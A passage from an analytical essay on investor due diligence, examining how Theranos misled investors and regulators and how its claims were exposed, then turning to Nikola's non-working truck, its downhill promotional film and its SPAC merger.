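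Other investors put in money without financial records. Daniel Mosley, a lawyer to wealthy families, invested $6 million even though he had asked for audited financial statements and never got them. Christopher Lucas, a venture capitalist, invested about $7 million through his firm without access to the company's financial information. Holmes had told him that a leak might let competitors "crush the company". That was a fair reason to hide the chemistry of a blood test, but a much weaker one to withhold an auditor's report from an investor who would sign a confidentiality agreement. The report would have exposed the revenue claims even to a reader who knew nothing about blood.

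### The null protocol

Investors, like the Walgreens executives before them, watched Theranos demonstrate its machines. Daniel Edlin, a project manager who reported to Holmes, gave visitors tours and helped set up the demonstrations. Staff pricked a visitor's finger and put the blood into a small container designed for the Edison. The visitor saw an Edison or a miniLab in the room and believed it was testing the sample.

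The machine was running a "null protocol", a program that made it appear to process blood without testing any. Staff took the sample to the laboratory, where they ran some of the tests on other companies' analysers, according to Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's appeal court opinion in *USA v. Holmes* (2025). CBS News reported that prosecutors showed the jury an email telling laboratory staff to "hand-off" the samples. Holmes received a copy of another email, from 2013, in which managers told Edlin to change or remove certain results.

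A visitor had little chance of noticing. The finger prick and the result were real, and the machine was closed, so a visitor couldn't see whether there was any blood inside or tell from the screen. If a real test went wrong, the "demo app" could hide the error. *Theranos' Test Demo Hid Failures From Investors* (Atkins, 2021) reported Edlin's testimony that staff had set up the devices this way at least once.

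The demonstration ran on another company's analyser, so a false claim would pass about as often as a true one. The likelihood ratio of a success was therefore close to 1.

Questioned by the defence, Edlin said that the null protocol was for guests who wanted to see the machine or its screens and were not having blood drawn. Sending samples to the laboratory, he said, matched what would happen to Walgreens customers' blood. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter had gone through the same procedure and written a favourable article. Edlin answered "Of course not" when the lawyer asked whether anyone had been trying to deceive visitors, The Almanac reported.

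This explanation seems reasonable for demonstrations in which guests gave no blood, since running an empty machine does not mislead them. It does not cover guests who gave blood and thought the machine in front of them was analysing it. The comparison with Walgreens does not help much either, because Theranos also hid from Walgreens's customers and investors which machines its laboratory used.

A visitor could have asked to put the sample container into the machine, sit beside it and wait for the result. The visitor would still have needed to send a second sample to an ordinary laboratory, in case the software hid a failure or staff changed the numbers.

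### The board

Theranos's directors reassured investors too. When PFM's staff saw the list of directors, one replied "Wowsy". The list included Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, both former secretaries of state, William Perry, a former secretary of defence, and Richard Kovacevich, who had run the bank Wells Fargo. James Mattis, a Marine general who later became secretary of defence, joined the board after leaving the military in 2013.

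Most of Theranos's directors came from government, the military or banking, and none of them had run a medical laboratory. Bill Frist, a former senator on the board, had been a heart surgeon, but surgeons order blood tests and leave others to validate the analysers. The board needed someone to ask which machine had produced each result and how often that machine had failed its quality checks.

A board member with that background might also have noticed how Theranos replaced its laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, who resigned in November 2014 because he felt pressured to vouch for results he did not trust. His replacement was Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours for the company that year.

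Holmes also held most of the shareholder votes, with shares that carried 100 times the voting power of ordinary ones. Shareholders elect a company's directors, so she could normally have replaced any director who opposed her. Lucas told other investors on a recorded call that she had "a firm grasp on the company". She gave up her majority only in 2018, when she settled with the SEC, according to the agency's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani* (2018).

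The directors could not outvote Elizabeth Holmes, but they could still question the laboratory staff, hire an expert or resign. Her voting control better explains why they could not have removed her than why they knew so little.

Mattis's case shows how uneven the directors' knowledge was. Holmes told investors that the army was using Theranos's device on the battlefield and in medical helicopters. Mattis, who commanded American forces in the Middle East until March 2013, testified that neither claim was true. There had been some small trials. Theranos sent a few devices to a military base in the United States, where they could not run the tests the military needed. A doctor with the US Africa Command wrote that an Edison "seemed to function well" in trials in three African countries.

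Any investor who had asked Mattis about Holmes's battlefield claims could have learned that she was lying. PFM and the DeVos office both took his presence on the board as a good sign, but neither appears to have asked him. Mattis could not have helped them assess the machines, though. He testified that he had not known that Theranos was using other companies' analysers for its patients' tests.

### Proxy due diligence

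Investors who trust a famous board are doing something close to proxy due diligence, in which investors rely on the presence of other reputable investors instead of doing their own checks. Aran and Geslevich Packin argue that proxy due diligence can be a rational choice for a venture fund and for the people whose money the fund invests.

The main reason investors skip thorough checks is diversification. Suppose a fund puts equal amounts into 50 start-ups. One is a fraud that loses everything, and the other 49 double the fund's money on average. Catching the fraud would save the fund one stake. But each honest founder who takes offence at the checks, or accepts a faster offer elsewhere, costs the fund an average profit of one stake. The checks therefore pay for themselves only if they drive away no more than one of the 49 honest founders. This assumes that the fund has no equally good use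 for the money, but it shows how a sensible investor could decide to skip the checks.

A fund that gets a reputation among founders for being slow or difficult may also see fewer good deals. Each fund would therefore prefer to leave the checking to the others, and if they all do so, nobody checks.

The law does little to change these incentives. The managers of a venture fund organised under Delaware law must avoid gross negligence, but their agreements with investors often weaken even this duty and rarely commit them to particular checks.

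The people most at risk are those who can't spread their risk across a portfolio. Aran and Geslevich Packin name employees, customers and suppliers. An employee has one job, and a patient usually has one blood test. Erin Tompkins, who used Theranos's service at a Walgreens in Arizona in 2015, received a result showing HIV antibodies in her blood. Later tests found none. She testified that she called Theranos to speak to someone in the laboratory and that nobody called her back.

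Theranos is an awkward example of proxy due diligence because most of its money did not come from venture funds. Aran and Geslevich Packin quote the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who argued in 2022 that nearly all of it came from "technology outsiders". The heirs to Walmart and Cox Communications invested, and so did the media owner Rupert Murdoch. Some venture specialists tried the service in Walgreens and declined to invest. But the venture capitalists Tim Draper and Donald Lucas both backed the company, and Christopher Lucas's firm invested without seeing Theranos's finances.

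The outsiders also had less reason to skip the checks. Venture investors can be careless about a single company if an occasional success returns many times their stake. But by 2014 investors valued Theranos at about $9 billion, so a twentyfold return would have required the company to be worth $180 billion. PFM and the DeVos family were taking an early investor's risks at a price that left much less room for gains.

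The investors could also absorb a loss better than some of the people whose money they managed. PFM invested for pension funds and for a "friends and family fund" of less wealthy individuals, who depended on PFM's checks much as patients did.

Proxy due diligence describes the DeVos office better than PFM, which did a good deal of its own checking. The definition is slightly too narrow even for the DeVos office, because Peterson was persuaded more by the names of Pfizer, Walgreens and the military than by those of other investors. Holmes had forged Pfizer's endorsement and exaggerated the military's. Walgreens was a real partner, but before signing it had relied on the same false drug-company reports, which Theranos had written. An investor who counted Pfizer and Walgreens as separate endorsements was therefore partly counting the same documents twice.

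### The criminal judgments

Holmes and Balwani had separate trials. At Holmes's trial, her lawyers spent days showing how much more the investors could have done to check Theranos's claims. The jury still convicted her of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud. Those three counts concerned PFM and two investors who had checked little, the DeVos office and Mosley. The jury could not agree on three other counts, about investors who had bought shares in late 2013, including Christopher Lucas.

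The jury acquitted Holmes of the charges involving patients. Those charges were for financial fraud, not for harm to patients (Idaho State Bar, 2022), so the acquittal was not a finding that the tests were accurate. A different jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those involving patients. The trial judge sentenced Holmes to just over 11 years in prison and Balwani to nearly 13, and ordered them to pay $452 million in restitution.

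In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the convictions, sentences and restitution order. It agreed with the defendants on two points. Some former employees who appeared as ordinary witnesses had strayed into expert testimony, but the court considered any error harmless. The trial judge should also have considered what the investors' shares were still worth after the fraud came to light. The court found that this made no difference, because the judge's own findings meant that the investors had lost their entire investment.

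The court issued an amended opinion in December 2025 that left the outcome the same (Nguyen, 2025, *Order and Amended Opinion*). It also refused Balwani's request for a rehearing, and no judge on the full court asked for a vote on one.

Balwani then petitioned the Supreme Court (No. 25-1330). He argued that prosecutors had failed to correct false testimony by investors and that the Ninth Circuit had applied the wrong standard in rejecting this complaint, according to Law360's *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*. The government waived its right to respond, and the justices were due to consider the petition on 28 September 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States* (2026). Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* reported that they declined to hear the case, which left his conviction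 and sentence in place.

Holmes was not part of that petition. In January 2026 she asked the Trump administration to shorten her sentence, according to *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (ABC News, 2026). She was still in prison that September, when *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026) reported that she would move to a halfway house in August 2027.

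## How outsiders established that Theranos's claims were false

From September 2013, anyone who lived near certain Walgreens stores could buy a Theranos blood test, and a few people did so to get evidence about the company that Holmes did not fully control. Others searched medical journals, spoke to former laboratory staff, or had a legal right to enter the laboratory.

### Buying the tests

Google Ventures, Google's investment arm, looked at Theranos in 2013 but did not invest. It could not work out how the technology could do what the company claimed. Bill Maris, who ran the firm, told Business Insider that there was too much "hand-waving", so he had someone from the life-science team take a test at a Walgreens. Theranos wanted more blood than one of its tiny containers would hold, and the employee refused a full draw from a vein. A week later, Theranos called him back to ask for more blood.

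Grossman, PFM's managing partner, got much the same evidence from his own visit but invested anyway after Holmes and Balwani explained it away. Google Ventures could turn Theranos down after one odd visit because an investor doesn't have to prove anything to decline. It also had no duty to warn anyone, and PFM and the DeVos office had already invested by the time Maris described the visit to Business Insider.

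One vein draw is weak evidence against Theranos's claims, but outsiders could easily collect more. Suppose the share of customers who needed a vein draw was either the 10% that Theranos had promised or the 40% that Walgreens was seeing. Three visitors who all needed one would be 64 times as likely in the second case, as long as they went to different stores. Three patients at one site on one morning would be weaker evidence, because a local problem might lead staff to use vein draws for everyone. A reporter for Arizona Public Radio (2018) described a visit to a testing site where every patient that day had blood drawn from a vein. A Theranos press officer blamed bad luck and timing, and asked the reporter to erase a recorded conversation with the employee who was drawing the blood.

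In July 2015 a team from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, bought tests on a much larger scale, without needing or receiving Theranos's cooperation. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Schadt and Dudley, 2016) compared Theranos with Quest and LabCorp, the two leading independent laboratory companies in America. The team recruited 60 healthy adults in Phoenix and took 14 samples from each: six for Quest, six for LabCorp and two finger-prick samples for Theranos. Running 22 common tests on every sample produced more than 18,000 measurements.

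Theranos placed 12.2% of its results outside the normal range, compared with 8.3% for LabCorp and 7.5% for Quest, according to IndustryWeek's *Theranos Tests Less Reliable Than Standard Ones, Study Finds*. A healthy person taking all 22 tests would get an average of 2.7 abnormal results from Theranos and fewer than two from either competitor. Theranos also failed to get a result from 2.2% of samples, which almost never happened at the other two. Its cholesterol readings were about 9% lower on average, according to The Scientist's *Inaccurate Cholesterol Tests from Theranos*, and the researchers warned that such differences could lead a doctor to the wrong decision about prescribing statins.

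Those figures were consistent with a somewhat worse laboratory, and nobody could have inferred fraud from them. Most of Theranos's results agreed with those of the other laboratories, and Quest and LabCorp also differed from each other more than the researchers had expected. Parloff (2016), in *Theranos Is Dealt Another Blow, With ‘Abnormal’ Results In New Lab Study*, quotes a pathologist, Frederick Kiechle, who thought the study was about as well organised as Theranos's secrecy allowed. But he agreed with Theranos that the study should have included a reference laboratory, such as those at the Centers for Disease Control. Without one, the study could show that Theranos's results differed from its competitors' but not whose results were correct.

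Another reasonable objection from Theranos was that drawing a lot of blood from a vein can spoil a finger-prick sample taken afterwards. The researchers replied that they had taken the vein samples first only half the time. But Duhaime-Ross's *Theranos isn’t as reliable as conventional labs* describes a day that began with vein draws at a clinic, which is hard to reconcile with that reply, so the order of sampling may explain some of the difference in results. Theranos also accused two of the researchers of a conflict of interest through a drug-discovery company. This objection seems much less serious, since the company did not sell blood tests.

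Schadt told Duhaime-Ross that the team's biggest problem was not knowing which machines Theranos had used. Theranos said that all the tests had run on "Theranos technology". The cholesterol tests cannot have run on the Edison, which could run only immunochemistry tests. According to Nguyen, Theranos ran finger-prick samples on either an Edison or a modified commercial analyser. The study's clearest error, in the cholesterol results, therefore probably came from another company's analyser that Theranos had modified.

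The study appeared in March 2016, eight months after the team took the samples. By then it would have been hard to repeat, because Theranos had largely stopped using finger pricks after an FDA inspector concluded that its blood container was an uncleared medical device.

### The missing papers

Searching the medical journals was even easier. In 2015 John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies why published research is often wrong, pointed out in *JAMA* that Theranos's science was missing from the peer-reviewed literature. He called this "stealth research". *Metabolic profiling* summarises his argument that secrecy makes it hard to tell which evidence to trust when possibly important ideas are mixed with aggressive company announcements and media hype. He later argued that any technology meant to change health care broadly should have peer-reviewed papers supporting it.

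Honest start-ups often publish nothing either. *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of companies that try to detect illness from speech, notes that papers take time and scarce money and have been found not to affect a company's valuation. The lack of a paper is therefore weak evidence against a young company with no customers. It was more suspicious in Theranos's case because the company had been selling tests to patients for more than a year. Some firms that measure small molecules in blood had made papers part of their business strategy, since independent validation is hard for a competitor to copy or buy. Theranos promised in October 2015 to publish its data and was still promising to do so five months later.

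Ioannidis's search for published papers required no access to Theranos, but it could show only that the public had no good evidence that the machine worked. He would have found the same thing if the machine had worked and Theranos had published no papers about it.

### What Shultz and Cheung saw

Tyler Shultz, a biology graduate and a grandson of the Theranos director George Shultz, joined the company in 2013. *Startup Ethics* (McGinn, 2022) describes an experiment Tyler Shultz worked on to validate a syphilis test. The Edison detected 65% of the infected samples on the first run and 80% on the second. Theranos put the figure at 95% in its validation report. A test with the first run's detection rate would miss 35 of every 100 infected patients, rather than the five implied by the report.

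Shultz took his concerns to Holmes, who sent him to Daniel Young, a vice-president. Young eventually admitted that Holmes sometimes exaggerated in interviews, but that did not explain an exaggeration in a validation report.

Shultz was also worried about the laboratory's proficiency testing. In early 2014, Theranos's staff ran some of the official samples on both Edisons and commercial analysers. *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015) reported that the results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a prostate cancer test, all of which Theranos was running on Edisons for patients. When an employee asked which results to report, Balwani replied that the samples "should have never run on Edisons to begin with". Former employees said he then told them to report only the commercial analysers' results.

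Using a false name, Shultz described the practice in March 2014 to an official at New York State's public-health laboratory, who called it "a form of PT [proficiency testing] cheating". Shultz wrote to Holmes again, received a harsh reply from Balwani and resigned.

Theranos later argued that preservatives in the official samples could distort the results of its unusual technology, and that no similar machines existed to compare it with. Preservatives may well have had some effect, but if the official samples could not test the Edison fairly, Theranos had no other outside check to offer.

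Erika Cheung joined Theranos in October 2013, straight from university, and ran its Edison machines in the laboratory that tested patients' blood. Before testing a patient's sample, staff ran one with a known value. The machine failed this check if its result was more than two standard deviations from that value. A machine performing to specification would fail about one time in twenty, but Cheung testified that the Edisons failed about one time in four. Once, after two failures in a row, a colleague from the research laboratory deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's sample and sent out the result. She said this happened often and that nobody had defined what an outlier was.

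Cheung refused to run a hepatitis C test on an Edison and used a commercial kit instead, which angered Balwani. When she raised the failed checks with him, he told her to decide whether she wanted to work there. She resigned in April 2014.

She had far less experience than the Johns Hopkins reviewers or PFM's analysts, but she had used the machine. The appeal court agreed with the trial judge that her conclusion required no expertise. The judge reasoned that if toasters of one model keep burning bread on normal settings, anyone who uses them can conclude that something is wrong with the model. Expertise mattered more for comparing the Edison's results with those from commercial analysers. Mark Pandori, one of the laboratory's directors, testified that the gaps between them would not look large to a layperson. An investor who had obtained both sets of results might still have needed an expert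 like him to interpret them.

### How the accounts reached the *Wall Street Journal*

Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director who resigned in November 2014, had kept copies of his emails with Holmes and Balwani in a personal account. He told Richard Fuisz, a doctor and inventor whom Theranos had sued, that the company was putting patients at risk. When John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* called, Rosendorff spoke to him in detail and gave him some of the emails. According to McGinn, Shultz and Cheung also spoke to Carreyrou, and Shultz gave him documents.

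Theranos threatened to sue Shultz and Cheung, and Shultz's parents spent heavily on lawyers. A lawyer for the company also threatened the widow of Ian Gibbons, a Theranos biochemist, after she told Carreyrou that her husband had said nothing was working. Company representatives visited doctors and patients who had talked to the newspaper and asked three of them to sign statements saying it had misrepresented them, and two did.

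The article, published in October 2015, cited four former employees in reporting that the Edison had handled only a small fraction of the tests Theranos sold at the end of 2014. One of them, who had held a senior position, put the number at 15, though it was actually 12. Former employees also said that staff diluted finger-prick samples to reach the volume that commercial machines needed. Laboratory specialists told Carreyrou that routine dilution could make errors more likely.

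Theranos called its preparation methods trade secrets and denied that its results were inaccurate. But its outside lawyer, David Boies, conceded that the company did not yet use its device for every test, and called the move to doing so "a journey". His concession contradicted what Holmes and Balwani had told some investors. During Carreyrou's reporting, Theranos deleted from its website a claim that many of its tests needed only a few drops of blood. Its chief lawyer said the deletion was for "marketing accuracy".

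Readers could dismiss the four former employees, whom the newspaper did not name, as people with a grudge. The emails and the lawyer's concession were much harder to dismiss.

### The inspection of 2015

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, could enter Theranos's laboratory without Holmes's permission. Its inspectors arrived unannounced in late September 2015, before the article came out, and returned in November.

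Inspectors had visited Theranos's laboratories before. Arizona's health department inspected the Scottsdale laboratory in April 2015, but that laboratory used conventional machines and blood from veins, according to teaching slides from LSUHSC, a medical university in Louisiana. An inspector there would not have seen an Edison. The California laboratory did have Edisons, but Theranos kept them out of sight during an inspection in late 2013 and showed the inspector only the room with the commercial analysers, according to Carreyrou's 2018 book *Bad Blood*. The proficiency results would not have raised suspicion either, because they came from commercial machines.

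In September 2015, Cheung emailed CMS a detailed account of what she had seen, so this time the inspectors knew what to look for. CMS had apparently received a similar warning before. New York's health department told Carreyrou that it had received a complaint about Theranos in April 2014, 17 months before the inspection that found the problems, and had forwarded it to CMS.

The inspectors examined quality-control results, written procedures and staff qualifications. They found in a 121-page report that the Edison had often missed Theranos's own accuracy requirements, that some staff were unqualified or poorly trained, and that some freezers were at the wrong temperature (KFF Health News, *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*). Theranos had no quality-control procedure for the Edison until 15 May 2014, eight months after the launch. It had run checks before then, but it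 could not tell CMS (2016) what rules had set how often to run them or what counted as a pass. This closely matches the testimony about outliers from Cheung, who had left the month before the procedure began.

In January 2016, CMS told Theranos that its failings in haematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting, put patients in "immediate jeopardy". This was CMS's most serious finding. Fortune (2016) reported that 81 patients had received haematology results without adequate quality control over six months. Theranos correctly said that the finding did not apply to the whole laboratory. But the Edison could not run haematology tests, so Theranos had also been making dangerous mistakes with other companies' machines.

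### How Theranos came to void its results

CMS gave Theranos ten days to show that it had corrected the problems, and later extended the deadline. In its reply that February, Theranos proposed to review the Edison's quality-control data in batches of ten and void patients' results from any period in which the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average) exceeded 30%. The usual limit for a blood test is 10%, so the proposal would have kept results from periods when the variation was up to three times that limit. CMS rejected the reply in March, partly because Theranos had not explained how it identified the bad periods or shown that it had sent patients corrected reports.

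Holmes had hired a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to deal with the inspectors' report. Das reviewed the validation reports, the quality-control data for 2014 and 2015, and the distribution of patients' results. He concluded that every test result Theranos had reported from an Edison might have affected a patient, and that the machine was unsuitable for clinical use. When he told Holmes that the Edisons seemed never to have worked, she blamed the way the laboratory had run them, an explanation he found unconvincing.

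Theranos then voided every patient result that the Edison had produced. At Holmes's trial, her lawyers tried to keep this from the jury on the grounds that American courts generally exclude evidence of safety improvements that a company makes after causing harm. The rule covers only voluntary improvements, and the appeal court upheld the trial judge's finding that Theranos had not voided the results voluntarily. In July 2016 CMS barred Theranos from running a clinical laboratory. Some 75,000 customers in Arizona later recovered $4.65 million in fees, or about $62 each.

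### Cost, speed and what each method missed

| Method | Access needed | Cost and speed | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at a Walgreens | None beyond a customer's | The price of a test, and about a week | Whether the results were accurate |
| The study by Kidd and colleagues | None beyond a customer's | A research team and 60 volunteers, and eight months to publication | Which machine ran each test, or which laboratory was right |
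| A search of medical journals | None | Some reading | Whether the machine worked |
| Former employees | Inside knowledge, and preferably documents | Lost jobs and legal threats, and 19 months from Shultz's complaint to the article | The state of the whole laboratory, since each saw only a part |
| The federal inspection | Legal power to enter and demand records | Public inspectors, and four months from the first visit to the January letter | What Holmes had told investors |

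None of the cheap methods can show which machine produced a wrong result. In November 2014, Maureen Glunz, an estate agent in Arizona, got abnormal readings for glucose, calcium and liver enzymes from Theranos. Her doctor sent her to a hospital, which found nothing wrong two days later. Theranos had drawn her blood from a vein, and the former employees said such samples went to ordinary commercial machines, so her case was evidence of a careless laboratory but probably not of a faulty Edison.

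Employees and inspectors could find out which machine had run a test, but the inspectors came partly because an employee had written to them. Their inspection then led to Das's review. The inspectors' report did not establish fraud, because an honest laboratory with poor procedures could have failed the same way. The judge told the jury that it could not convict Holmes merely for breaking laboratory rules. To prove that she had deceived investors, prosecutors had to compare what she knew about the laboratory with what she had told people like Grossman.

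## Nikola, General Motors and the truck that rolled downhill

Theranos could hide its analyser's faults because visitors could not see inside the case. Nikola, an American start-up that planned to sell hydrogen-powered trucks, made a claim that was much easier to test. Anyone who doubted that its first truck worked could have asked to see somebody drive it. The truck could not move under its own power, yet by mid-2020 Nikola had raised more than $1 billion, mostly from institutional investors, and had signed agreements with several large companies in the motor industry. Its market value briefly exceeded Ford's that summer.

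Trevor Milton founded Nikola in 2015. The company planned to power its trucks with fuel cells, which turn hydrogen into electricity, and to build the stations that made and sold the hydrogen. Nobody had yet sold a heavy truck of this kind. Hydrogen was expensive, and it made no sense to build stations before there were trucks to use them.

### What Nikola said it had

In December 2021 Nikola settled SEC fraud charges without admitting or denying the agency's findings. According to the SEC's *Nikola Corporation to Pay $125 Million to Resolve Fraud Charges* (2021), the order found that Milton had misled investors about the company's technology, production, hydrogen, orders and finances. The table's last column draws on the SEC's separate lawsuit against Milton and on Hindenburg Research's *Nikola*, a September 2020 report by an investment firm that was betting against Nikola's shares.

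| Claim | What Milton said | What the SEC's order found | What lay behind the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working truck | The Nikola One "fully functions and works" | It could not run under its own power in December 2016 or later | A prototype with no fuel cell or hydrogen tanks |
| In-house components | Nikola designed its own inverters, and other manufacturers wanted them | Milton misled investors about in-house production | An inverter that another company sold to the public, with tape over its label |
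| Cheap hydrogen | Nikola had cut the cost from $16 a kilogram to less than $3 | Milton misled investors about hydrogen production | No hydrogen production |
| Firm orders | Nikola had billions of dollars of committed orders | Milton misled investors about reservations and orders | About 14,000 reservations that customers could cancel |

Milton presented a forecast of Nikola's hydrogen costs as a current fact. In June 2020 he said he was paying less than 4 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity "everywhere I go", which an investor could have checked by asking for an electricity bill. The SEC alleges that Nikola had no contract with any electricity supplier and had never made a kilogram of hydrogen. Its financial plan assumed a price of 3.5 cents and put electricity at 75–85% of the cost of hydrogen. Splitting water takes roughly 55 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so hydrogen would cost about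 $2.40 per kilogram under the plan. Milton's figure of "below $3" looks like the plan's target.

In July 2020, an interviewer pressed Milton on this, and he acknowledged that Nikola was producing no hydrogen. The next month, he told a television audience that the cost of hydrogen was "now below $4".

The orders were also weaker than they sounded. About a third of the reservations, worth some $3.5 billion, came from one haulage company, U.S. Xpress, which Hindenburg Research noted had only $1.3 million in cash. That comparison is a little unfair, because Nikola planned to lease its trucks, so a haulier wouldn't need the full price in the bank. The bigger weakness was that customers could cancel at no cost, which gave them little reason to check whether the truck worked before signing.

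### The unveiling of December 2016

Nikola invited possible investors, suppliers and customers to see the Nikola One on 1 December 2016 and streamed the event online. Four months earlier, Milton had switched the design from natural gas to hydrogen, which left too little time to fit and test the new parts. Milton went ahead with the event, although the SEC alleges that the chief engineer had told him a few weeks earlier that the truck would not work unless Nikola postponed the event.

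On stage, Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, said the vehicle was "a real truck" and "not a pusher". He said Nikola would put a chain across the seats to keep anyone from driving it off the stage. The next day he told an interviewer that a pusher is a vehicle that "they just push and it doesn't move".

According to the SEC, an external cable powered the truck's electrical parts. The gearboxes were unassembled, and the dashboard screens were ordinary tablets. Hindenburg Research later published a photograph of the cable coming up through the floor of the cab. Its sources said the truck contained turbines designed for natural gas, although an artist had stencilled "H2" on the side.

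Guests could touch the truck and look at the screens, which were among the few things that had power. The chain gave them a reason not to expect a drive. A supplier considering working with Nikola could have asked to see the truck move a few metres the next morning, and Milton's answer would have been informative either way.

Bloomberg reported in June 2020 that the truck had lacked essential parts. Milton replied that it could have been driven with more testing, and that Nikola had chosen not to drive it for safety reasons. According to the SEC, one of Nikola's engineers described the truck as "not even remotely ready to operate". On the day of his reply, Milton told a director that the share price had gone up after he responded.

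Nikola also argued in September 2020 that the Nikola One was not a pusher, because its designers had meant it to drive. It defined a pusher as a vehicle not designed to move by its own propulsion. Under that definition, an empty shell is not a pusher if its designers intend to add a motor. The definition also contradicts the one Milton gave in 2016. Nikola added that the gearbox had worked in a bench test before installation, which is hard to reconcile with the SEC's allegation that some of its parts had not arrived.

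### The film of the truck "in motion"

Nikola stopped working on the Nikola One after the unveiling. In early 2018, a truck parts maker wanted to film it for a commercial. According to the SEC's complaint, a trailer carried the truck to the site, where the crew towed it to the top of a slope and filmed it rolling down, repeating this for a total of three runs. Milton was there. He obtained the footage, had an employee cut a short clip, and approved the clip after it had been sped up to two to three times the original speed.

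The road, near Grantsville in Utah, runs straight for two miles on a slope of about 3%. Gravity pulls a vehicle downhill there with a force of about 3% of its weight, while the rolling resistance of truck tyres is usually less than 1% of the weight, so the truck needed no motor. The slope is gentle enough for a well-placed camera to make the road look level.

Nikola posted the clip on 25 January 2018 with the words "Behold, the Nikola One in motion". In the same post, Nikola said that test vehicles would reach customers in 2019 and that its trucks would beat any other in acceleration and range. Trade publications described the footage as "road testing". Nikola also played it at a ceremony where the governor of Arizona announced the company's new factory.

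Fox Business' *Nikola Motors issues response to short-seller's 'fraud' claim* noted that Nikola did not deny how the crew had made the film after Hindenburg Research exposed it. The company argued that another firm had shot the footage, and that Nikola had called it "In Motion" and never "under its own propulsion". Both points are accurate, although the truck was moving only because it was rolling downhill.

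The caption misleads because readers infer from it that the truck is moving under its own power. Almost anything on wheels will roll down a hill, so a truck maker would have no other reason to announce that its truck is moving. The talk of acceleration and range encourages this false inference. American securities law forbids a company to leave out a fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. In its complaint, the SEC argued that Milton had done this by leaving out that gravity was moving the truck.

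A checker can deal with a caption like this by writing out what it leads viewers to infer and asking the seller to sign that statement. Milton could truthfully say that the truck was in motion, but not that its own motor was driving it along a level road at the speed shown.

Nikola also argued that the film was irrelevant by 2020, because the company had been private when the film was made and its investors at the time had known what the truck could do. Those investors may have known, but the clip stayed online until at least September 2020, by which time anyone could buy Nikola's shares. Nikola had a stronger argument in its later prototypes, which Bosch had largely built and which did drive. It said that one had delivered beer on public roads in November 2019, running on hydrogen. The film was therefore poor evidence about the trucks of 2020, but much better evidence of how far an investor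 should trust Milton's claims about hydrogen or orders.

### The merger with a listed shell company

Nikola went public in June 2020 by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company with no business of its own. A SPAC sells shares to the public, holds the cash, and usually has about two years to find a private company to merge with. The private company then takes over the SPAC's stock exchange listing.

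In an ordinary flotation, the banks that sell the shares can be liable for false statements in the prospectus unless they have made a reasonable investigation. In 2020 it was unclear whether any bank had this liability when a SPAC merged with its target. Most of the checking fell to the sponsor, the person or firm that set up the shell. Sponsors typically get about a fifth of the shell's shares for very little money, but the shares become worthless if no merger happens in time, so sponsors have a strong reason to complete a deal with somebody.

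Nikola merged with VectoIQ, a SPAC led by Steve Girsky, a former vice-chairman of GM. VectoIQ identified Nikola as a target in November 2019 and signed the merger agreement on 2 March 2020, eleven weeks before its deadline, which shareholders could vote to extend. The merger brought in VectoIQ's own cash of about $230 million and another $525 million from institutions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists the fund manager Fidelity among the leaders of the institutional investment.

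According to FreightWaves' *Shell stuffing*, Girsky had looked at more than 100 companies. To examine Nikola, he recruited an "army" of hydrogen and fuel-cell experts, many of whom had worked at GM. He said they wanted to know whether Nikola still had to invent something or only needed money for engineering. They concluded that the remaining problems were "engineering issues, not technical issues".

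That was a sensible question for someone deciding whether Nikola could build a truck. But it was about the future, and a company with a feasible plan can still lie about how much of it is finished. The experts might have been right about fuel cells even though Nikola had never made any hydrogen. Girsky's public account of his checks does not mention comparing Milton's past statements with the facts.

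The merger contract gave VectoIQ little protection against false claims about the technology. It contained representations, which are formal statements by a company that something is true, and which the other side may rely on for matters it has not verified itself. VectoIQ's *S-4* (2020), the prospectus for the merger, warned shareholders that these might be a way of allocating risk between the parties rather than statements of fact. It listed 23 subjects that Nikola's representations covered, including its accounts, taxes, insurance and intellectual property, but none was whether the truck or the hydrogen station worked. The representations also expired when the merger took effect, so VectoIQ could not have used them to claim compensation afterwards.

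The shareholders' vote did not test the technology either. Renaissance Capital's *Electric vehicle startup Nikola set to begin trading under symbol NKLA* (2020) reported that nearly all of them approved the deal. VectoIQ's shares had been trading between $20 and $30, while the institutions were paying $10. A shareholder who doubted hydrogen could still vote for the merger and sell at a profit.

Bloomberg's *Nikola Founder Milton’s Fall Reveals What His Backers Feared* reported that investors led by Fidelity doubted Milton's ability to deliver products and successfully pressed for his removal as chief executive before the listing. He became executive chairman, which he described on a podcast as a promotion. The new chief executive reported to him, and he said he could take over any division at any time. In January 2020 he had told a director who wanted more independent board members that it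 was most important that he "fully control the board at all times". Fidelity and its allies had treated Milton as a poor manager, but changing his title did not limit his public statements. He posted or replied on Twitter about 2,300 times in 2020, up from 137 the year before, and kept count of the amateur investors buying the shares.

### What General Motors checked

On 8 September 2020, GM and Nikola announced a partnership. GM would engineer and build the Badger, an electric pickup Nikola had announced in February, and would supply batteries and fuel cells for Nikola's other vehicles. In return, GM would receive new Nikola shares worth $2 billion, an 11% stake, according to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2020). GM estimated its total benefit at more than $4 billion. Nikola's shares rose by about 40% that day.

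Two days later Hindenburg Research accused Nikola of fraud, and reporters asked GM how it had checked the company. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that a "very capable team" had done "appropriate diligence". Bloomberg's *How diligent was GM about its deal with Nikola?* reports that GM said this had involved a "thorough review of business, legal and technical matters" but declined to give details. Outsiders therefore don't know which documents GM asked for, or whether its engineers asked about the Nikola One.

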